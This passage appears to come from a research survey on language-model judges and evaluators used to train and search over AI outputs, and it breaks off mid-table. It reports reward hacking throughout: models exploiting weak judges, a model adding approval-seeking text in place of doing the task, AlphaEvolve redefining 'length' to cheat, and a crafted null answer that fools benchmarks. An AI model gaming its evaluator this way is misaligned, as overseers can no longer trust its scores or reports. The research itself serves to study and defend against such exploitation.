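A judge also needs a source for its standards. The best rubrics for medical answers relied on reference answers. Motif's usual prompt mentioned maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon, so part of the standard came from the researchers. Agents still did well when the prompt left out these hints, but then the standard had to come from what Llama 2 had learned about NetHack in training. A judge would have much less knowledge to draw on for a new game that nobody had written about.

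A fixed function that nobody could have written as code is still useful, but this argument gives reason to doubt that it measures the goal in the prompt. A judge asked to reward sound medical advice may instead reward text that resembles sound medical advice in its training data. The two standards could give nearly the same scores on familiar answers.

### Evidence that would separate the two

If a judge really makes a new goal gradable, training on its scores should also improve measures that the judge had no part in, but if it only rewards a resemblance to the goal, the gains should shrink or vanish there. Motif passes this test on the game score. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but they used GPT-4o-mini for both the training rewards and the HealthBench grades, so that result is weaker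 evidence. The relative advantage was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

Zhao and colleagues had four human experts grade anonymous texts. The average grade rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter version. This is strong evidence that the gains don't appear only when language models do the grading. But the experts used the same criteria and scoring scale as the language models, so the result is better evidence that the models applied the criteria properly than that the criteria were right.

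Researchers can also test a judge before training anything with it. In three simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues measured how closely different judges matched the true scores on recordings excluded from the judges' training, then trained robots with each judge. The judges' accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the robots' success.

The judge should also be independent of the proposer, or of the model that produces the outputs. If both have the same blind spot, flawed candidates are likely to get good scores. Suppose 10 candidates have a serious flaw. An independent judge that misses a fifth of them lets 2 through, while one that shares the blind spot and misses nine-tenths lets 9 through.

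In Writer-R1, Qwen3-32B wrote the training requests, rubrics and example texts, and also graded the results. The models being trained came from the same family. On HelloBench, a different writing benchmark judged by a DeepSeek model, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.059, compared with 0.182 on the other benchmark, and its summaries got worse. The tasks also differ, so the choice of judge may explain only part of the gap.

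Finally, the judge has to remain accurate on candidates unlike those on which people have checked it. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a pot but placed an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5. The two judges trained by Lee and colleagues gave it 4 and 5, although their training had included videos paired with the wrong instructions. The example was chosen to illustrate the advantage of the paper's own model, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

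A search produces unfamiliar candidates by design, and training a model on a judge's scores can lead it to exploit the judge's errors. Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif's reward network once, on messages collected by agents learning to maximise the game score. Wang and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of images from their current agent, so their reward network could adjust to new behaviour. The vision-language model that judged those comparisons stayed the same, although some other systems retrain the judge itself.

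People can check for this problem by comparing pairs of candidates from early rounds and pairs from late rounds themselves. With 200 pairs from each stage, their rate of agreement with the judge has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A fall from 78% to 60% would therefore be hard to explain by chance, and would mean the judge had become a worse guide to the goal even if its scores were still rising.

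## How language-model judges hold up under optimisation

A judge can agree with human ratings of ordinary answers and still be wrong about answers selected for their high scores from that judge. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are excellent. The judge gives top marks to 90 of the excellent answers and to 10 mediocre ones, so it judges 980 answers correctly, or 98%. If the model then learns to write only the kind of mediocre answer that gets top marks, the same judge will be wrong every time.

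### Agreement on ordinary answers

Early support for language-model judges came from their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared verdicts from language models with those of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. The strong models' verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

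Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the comparison with 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, JudgeBench tests whether the judge picks the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one. The table gives the agreement rate for six of the judges, with Cohen's κ in brackets. Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

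| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) | 94.3% (0.88) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) | 94.0% (0.88) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) | 88.3% (0.75) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) | 82.9% (0.62) |

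GPT-4o is within two points of the best judges on MT-Bench but about 30 points behind the best on JudgeBench. The 80% agreement reported in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

Norman and colleagues attribute the low κ of 0.51 on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If two verdicts are equally common, 84.9% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but κ probably includes them.

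None of these benchmarks tests a judge on answers from a model trained to please that judge.

### True quality under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a search optimises harder against an imperfect judge. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a chat model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

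They used two methods. Best-of-N sampling writes N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chat model itself. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

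R is the gain over the original model, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The coefficients differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N peak follows from the slope, α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. The gain there is α²/4β, and it is back to zero at twice that d. The following table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 for both judges:

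| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain, better judge (β = 0.2) | Gain, worse judge (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the worse judge, quality peaks at about 12 samples and is back to its starting level by 1,400. The judge's score would keep rising down the table, so someone who saw only that score would have no reason to stop adding samples.

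The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently than the best-of-N curve. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the model and to make it worse. The same divergence in nats therefore doesn't mean that the two methods optimised equally hard against the judge.

Some of the shortfall is the selection bias that noisy scores cause in any search. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy's and never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from something other than such noise, such as errors that are worse on unusual answers.

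### Later experiments with newer judges

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the gold score and found that the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. A model trained with a DPO-style loss can therefore get worse with more optimisation even when training uses no judge.

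*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates performance to the amount of data behind the proxy. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the divergence allowed. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Going from 100,000 to a million raises √(ln M) by about 10%.

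Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with language-model judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its grades, and three chat models then trained on the smaller judges' grades. When a judge gave its grade without reasoning first, most of the chat models ended up with a 9 from that judge while their grade from the gold judge fell. This happened with every judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold judge's grades fell later and generally peaked higher.

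School mathematics problems have known answers, so they allow a check that doesn't depend on a gold model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the verdicts of unchanging judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on new problems before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Model in training | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
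|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about five percentage points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so the flat result in the last row comes from the judge. The smaller model gained little even when rewarded for correct answers. One solution that the 7B judge accepted was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

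The same thing happens with much stronger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

### Biases on ordinary answers

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question would not have revealed the bias. Averaging over both orders largely cancels it.

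Length now seems to affect judges' verdicts much less than it did in 2023. Across all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But that figure is an average over ordinary answers. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained to criticise solutions wrote increasingly long criticisms until it won almost every time.

Style can still move scores by several points. One of the models that Liu and colleagues trained on a judge's preferences won more than 95% of its comparisons on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with a language-model judge. Its score fell to 86.2% with the benchmark's adjustment for style.

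A judge may also favour its own writing, but a strong model's answers may actually be better, so researchers have to control for quality when measuring this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed modest leniency of this kind, too small to change the ranking of the models.

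Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing, is less of a concern in the DiscoPOP search because GPT-4 graded text from a Gemma model rather than its own. The bias could still affect the grades if GPT-4 wrote some of the preferred answers in the training pairs.

### Constant answers that win

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", which answers every question with the same uninformative text, crafted to mislead the judge. The model achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers crafted the text on the assumption that they had no access to the benchmarks' questions.

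Most of DiscoPOP's results come from those two benchmarks, where it scored 14.78% and 7.916. Lu and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. The correlation describes how the benchmark ranks ordinary chat models, so it can be accurate even if a model can raise its score by exploiting the judge.

The null model weakens the argument that a loss must be better because it did well on both benchmarks, since the same kind of trick works on both. It doesn't show that DiscoPOP's gains are false, because people designed the null model's text as an attack, while the DiscoPOP models learned from stored preference pairs and never trained on the judge's grades. The null model doesn't affect the test with a sentiment classifier.

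### Choosing a loss or training on the grade

At 3.6 nats, the limit given earlier for choosing among 100 independent losses, the better judge in the table of invented coefficients had not yet reached its peak, but the worse one was well past it. Coefficients for answers don't carry over to losses, though. A search over answers can pick a single text that the judge overrates, whereas a loss affects the grade only through a whole training run. To exploit GPT-4, a loss would have to make the model repeat a flaw that raises GPT-4's grades in many answers. In a search over 100 losses, noise in the grades is probably a bigger problem than exploitation.

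Training directly on the verdicts is very different. Wang measured exploitation as

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is its value at the start. The two weakest judges reached h = 0.5 after about 19 training steps with the smaller model. Each step uses 64 answers, so this took about 1,200 verdicts. With the 7B judge and the larger model it took about 5,800. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set, by comparison, requires about 320,000 ratings per pass.

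Some errors never cause trouble because the model in training never produces the answers that trigger them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first from

exposure = (answers per step) × (share of answers with the flaw) × (share of those the judge accepts)

Suppose each step has 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The model should exploit the first flaw sooner, although the judge is worse at catching the second.

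Lyu and colleagues tested this with judges that compare an answer with a reference. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, but this was also the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The researchers had to plant the flaws in the starting models, because only 19 of 174,760 normal answers contained any of the 14 they studied. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false acceptance is often the only reward in a group of answers and so has a large effect on training.

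An outer search can put more optimisation pressure on a judge than the figure for 100 losses suggests, because feeding high-scoring candidates back into the prompt can make a rare flaw common among later candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) raises this concern about automated prompt search against a biased judge. If the proposer is allowed to write a reward function that calls the judge, inner training optimises against the judge directly, even if the outer search tries few rewards.

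### More judges

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, or contradicts it, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

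The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On a second data set, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

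*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence among ten open models, whose votes were equivalent to those of 3.51 independent judges. The figure was 3.36 on a general-preference dataset and 2.89 on a safety dataset.

A panel can still correct errors peculiar to one bad judge. But a candidate that exploits an error most of the judges share will get most of the votes, so a search will favour it.

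### Judges that reason before grading

Reasoning judges could be exploited in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, even though chat models trained on their grades also got higher and higher grades from the gold judge, with no late fall. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to approve. It did so in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

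The trick also worked on judges that weren't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all gave high marks to answers that didn't do what the user asked, even though the three differ in size and the training judge comes from a different developer than the other two. Several changes to the gold judge's prompt, including rules aimed at this trick, didn't stop the trick from working.

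A judge's agreement with the gold judge did little to predict whether chat models would exploit it. After fine-tuning, agreement was 89.3 out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 87.8 for the largest judge that didn't reason. The reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Without that step, their agreement was still 85 to 86, but the chat models exploited them just as they had exploited the judges that didn't reason.

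### Reference answers and rubrics

A judge that is given the correct answer does not have to solve the problem, but a weak judge can still misjudge whether an answer matches. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the true answer to each school mathematics problem. The model being trained soon raised its score with stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy peaked early. Limiting how far or how abruptly the model could change prevented the worst of this.

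A judge with better overall accuracy can also be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a 97.9%-accurate verifier with the 93.3%-accurate model it was developed from. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the other. Models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate verifier in only one run. Another small verifier, xVerify, accepted each planted flaw on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. Reference answers can therefore work well, at least against known flaws, if the judge compares responses with them strictly.

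Rubrics help more when the judge applying them is strong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model on medical questions with each of two judges, and had three frontier models check each rubric item that the judge newly credited during training. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an item that asks for two things when the answer contained only one, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

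A strong judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. When the three frontier models compared the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

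*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that more detailed instructions improved most judges with at least 14 billion parameters but not most smaller ones, and that using a second judge to check the first was largely ineffective. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% across 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

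### Other families and opposing critics

Choosing a judge from a different family than the proposer reduces self-preference, but it doesn't guarantee a better judge. In Wang's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 model trained with three judges of similar size. The exploitation measure h settled at 0.37 with the Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 with the Llama judge and 0.85 with the OLMo judge. The judge from the model's own family was exploited least, perhaps because it was better at telling right from wrong answers at the start. On this evidence, a less accurate judge from another family is a poor replacement for a more accurate one from the proposer's own family.

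Kenton and colleagues kept the weak judge but also gave it a critic's argument against each solution. One model played both solver and critic. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so the critic gained by pointing out errors that the judge might miss. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The judge also stayed accurate for much longer, which matters more when there are no correct answers to show when training should stop.

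This worked only when the criticisms were limited in length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length alone, but also kept it from explaining errors that take longer to describe.

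## Evaluators that are revised during the search

The judges in those experiments stayed the same while the models learned to exploit them. One remedy is to revise the evaluator during the search. People can rewrite it between runs, a language model can write new evaluators, or a judge can be trained alongside the model it grades. The search can also reward candidates for being new or interesting instead of good. Each approach needs a way to tell whether the revised evaluator is better than the old one.

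### People who rewrite the score

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They created more than 2,300 experiments on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function during a run, so the mathematicians revised the score by starting a new experiment.

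The interface made it easy to revise the evaluator during the search. An assistant turned an English description into a starting program and an evaluation function. Participants tried both in a short test, and a second agent looked for known ways to cheat. One participant working on a matrix problem began with short experiments and ended with runs of several days.

One reason to revise a score was a lack of progress. A participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat cuts) as possible. The score did not show whether a set of six hyperplanes was close to becoming a set of five. The participant considered partial credit for slicing most edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

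The size of such a penalty affects whether an incomplete solution can score better than a complete one. Suppose the search minimises the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty times the share of edges missed. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores 6. With a penalty of 20, five hyperplanes that miss 1% of the edges score 5.2, which is better. With a penalty of 200 they score 7, which is worse, but missing fewer edges still improves the score.

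Participants also revised scores that AlphaEvolve had exploited. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one run, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The checking agent caught common tricks beforehand, but others still appeared during runs.

DeepMind's in-house experts had earlier spent many months looking for constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Bérczi's paper from the outside study, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), reports that revising the scoring design took more time than anything else in the project. For example, the design had to let a quantity stay level for a limited number of steps before it fell. Bérczi's second paper, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), makes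 the same argument for smooth scores as Georgiev and colleagues.

The mathematicians judged for themselves whether a new score was better, mostly by looking at the objects the search produced, pictures of those objects and the progress chart. Bäuerle and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how much each revision helped. They also built the interface they were studying, and the participants faced no strict limits on computing. But the work led to several papers with new mathematical results.

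### Evaluators that a language model writes

In LEARN-Opt, the metrics stayed fixed once a language model had written them. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps rewriting its evaluators during the search. The system is meant for problems where a proper test takes hours or days.

A common shortcut is a proxy, a fast program that predicts the result of the real test. A fixed proxy is risky, as an experiment with a fluorescent protein showed. Researchers trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then searched more widely for variants with high predicted brightness. The predictions rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

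Janus works like this:

1. A language model writes candidate programs, and the current proxies score them.
2. At intervals, a promising candidate gets a real evaluation. The choice favours high predicted quality, but also uncertainty and novelty. Some candidates skip the proxies, in case all the proxies misjudge the same kind of program.
3. The language model also writes new proxies. It sees the task, earlier proxies and their ranking mistakes. Real results then set any adjustable numbers in the code.
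4. The search keeps the proxies that rank the real results best. Between these reviews, a proxy gains influence when a program it recommended turns out to be an improvement, and loses influence when it doesn't.

The score for a proxy e is

G(e) = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ

R measures how far the best program among the proxy's top choices falls short of the true best. N measures how closely those top choices match the true ranking, and ρ is the rank correlation over all tested programs. λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest weights because a proxy only has to find the best programs.

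Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no proxies. They counted the real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies had at the end:

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
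| Delivering perishable stock | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%. The rewritten proxies also ranked later programs better than the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the top-three rankings rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for the battery, from 0 to 0.69 for the network, and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the light filter.

The effect of rewriting the proxies on the final result is less certain. Without rewriting, the improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the light filter. Each figure is based on three runs, and the light-filter results varied a lot between runs.

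The real evaluator and the formula for G never change. Only a program that passes the real evaluator can join the population or become the reported winner, so a bad proxy, like a bad rating in DeepEvolve, can only waste effort. Janus therefore extends the search to goals that are resource-intensive to measure, though someone still has to supply the real evaluator.

A language model can also speed up the real evaluator. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), AlphaEvolve rewrote the checking code for a problem about dividing the points of a network into groups, and made it up to 10,000 times faster. For three groups, the slow part of the check went from about 3^m steps to about 3^(m/3), which is a drop from 14 million to 243 when m is 15. As long as the new code returns the same scores, the goal of the search doesn't change.

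*MEMENTO* (2026) uses language-model judges to choose between evaluators. It records episodes of an initial robot policy, and a language model writes several programs that score the recordings. The judges compare the programs and pick one by majority vote. The model then writes variations on the winner, and the process repeats for a few generations. The last winner stays fixed while the search improves the policy. Because all the evaluators score the same recordings of the initial policy, this procedure can't detect an evaluator that fails only on the behaviour of later policies.

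### Judges that learn alongside the model

A judge that learns might keep up with the model it grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for both jobs:

1. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, learns from 3,200 answers written by people and from 1,630 examples of grading. The researchers kept only grading examples that agreed with human rankings.
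2. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new requests.
3. It grades each answer three times out of five, using a fixed rubric, and averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers to each request form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO. The new version does the writing and grading in the next round.

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, was 9.94% after the first step. Two rounds of self-training raised it to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Answers also became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates are not adjusted for length. The researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and their preference was also clearer for the later versions.

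The judge improved too, but mostly before the self-training began. Training on the grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training then raised it to 81.7%.

In the loop, the new judge automatically replaces the old one without any test of whether it is better. People chose the rubric beforehand, and it gave 65.1% agreement, compared with 26.6% for another wording they tried. A different model, Claude 2, also compared answers during training to help decide when to stop.

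Yuan and colleagues ran only three versions of the model and expected the gains to level off. They saw little improvement in mathematics and reasoning and suggest that self-training mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics. Its method instead has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

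A simplified version shows how this limit can arise. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Training then tries to make

log [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] − log [π_new(y′)/π_old(y′)] = log π_old(y) − log π_old(y′)

for any two answers y and y′. If it succeeds exactly, log [π_new(y)/π_new(y′)] is twice its old value, so each round squares the odds. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1. The model becomes more consistent, but an answer it thought less likely can never overtake one it thought more likely. A judge that reasons before grading isn't limited in this way, because it may notice an error in an answer the model was likely to write.

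*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model's judging directly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 writes seven answers to each request and grades each answer 11 times. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" for the answer whose grades varied most, comparing pairs of judgements and picking the one that applied the rubric more accurately. The model trains on preference pairs made from the best and worst judgements, as well as on pairs of answers.

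The researchers compared this with ordinary self-rewarding. Both versions favoured shorter answers among those with similar grades, which stopped answers from growing much. GPT-4 was the judge on both benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length:

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
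| Before self-training | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Self-rewarding gained almost nothing on AlpacaEval in round 4, while meta-rewarding was still improving. On Arena-Hard, the final difference of 1.8 points between the two methods is within the margin of error.

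The results do not clearly show that the meta-judge made the model a better judge. In round 4, the meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding model and 56.0% for the original Llama, but each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. When each model chose its own best and worst answers, the meta-rewarding and self-rewarding models both agreed with GPT-4 about 64.5% of the time. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

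The meta-judge also got worse as it trained. Given two judgements with different grades, it preferred the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say the meta-judge's bias towards one position prevented further improvement in the third.

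### Rewards for novelty and interest

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that scoring candidates by their progress toward a goal can keep a search from reaching it, a problem they call deception. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its score is its straight-line distance from the exit. A robot in a dead end beside the exit gets a high score, but the correct route may first lead away from the exit. A search that keeps the highest scorers will keep selecting robots that drive into the dead end.

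Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit. It keeps an archive of past behaviours, such as the places where earlier robots ended up, and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere different. *NOVELEAT*, a student project that combines novelty search with an objective, gives the score as

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μ_k are the k past behaviours closest to x. With k = 3, a robot in the dead end that finishes 1, 1 and 2 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 1.3. A robot that finishes 5, 6 and 7 metres from its nearest predecessors scores 6, even if it is much further from the exit. When later robots reach the same place, they score less. The archive changes with every addition, but the formula stays the same, and nothing in the search checks whether later scores are better than earlier ones.

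Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better on maze navigation and two-legged walking than an ordinary search for the objective.

A search that uses a formula to reward novelty can produce endless trivial variations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging cutlery. They argue that people can't write a formula for what is interesting, but that language models have absorbed a sense of it from human writing.

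OMNI chooses which tasks an agent practises. It first gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones started with equal weights, this would cut the share of practice on boring tasks from 86% to 0.6%.

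The main test used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers called 15 tasks interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By recent progress | 55 | 9 |
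| By recent progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%. The language model's choices worked almost as well as choices based on the researchers' definition of interesting, which shows that it can recognise needless repetition. Other experiments with synonyms and combined tasks gave similar results. But the researchers defined what was boring in each test and gave the model examples, so the tests don't show whether it would recognise a task whose value nobody had yet noticed.

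In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote code to check them. For one published task, "Slice the potato with the knife," the code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced, but not that the agent used the knife. The agent learned more tasks than with either alternative, but the researchers counted only the tasks each method had tried, so the methods weren't compared on the same tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments that are also written as code, so it isn't restricted to one game or kitchen.

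### The regress argument

A sceptic could argue that none of these methods removes the fixed evaluator. Suppose a search replaces its evaluator F with a new one, F′, whenever F′ is better. The search needs a test, G, to decide which is better, and G is itself an evaluator because it scores evaluators. If G never changes, it ultimately determines what the search can select. If G can change, the search needs another test to decide when, and the same problem applies to that test.

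The methods above stop this regress in different places:

| Method | What changes | What accepts the change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
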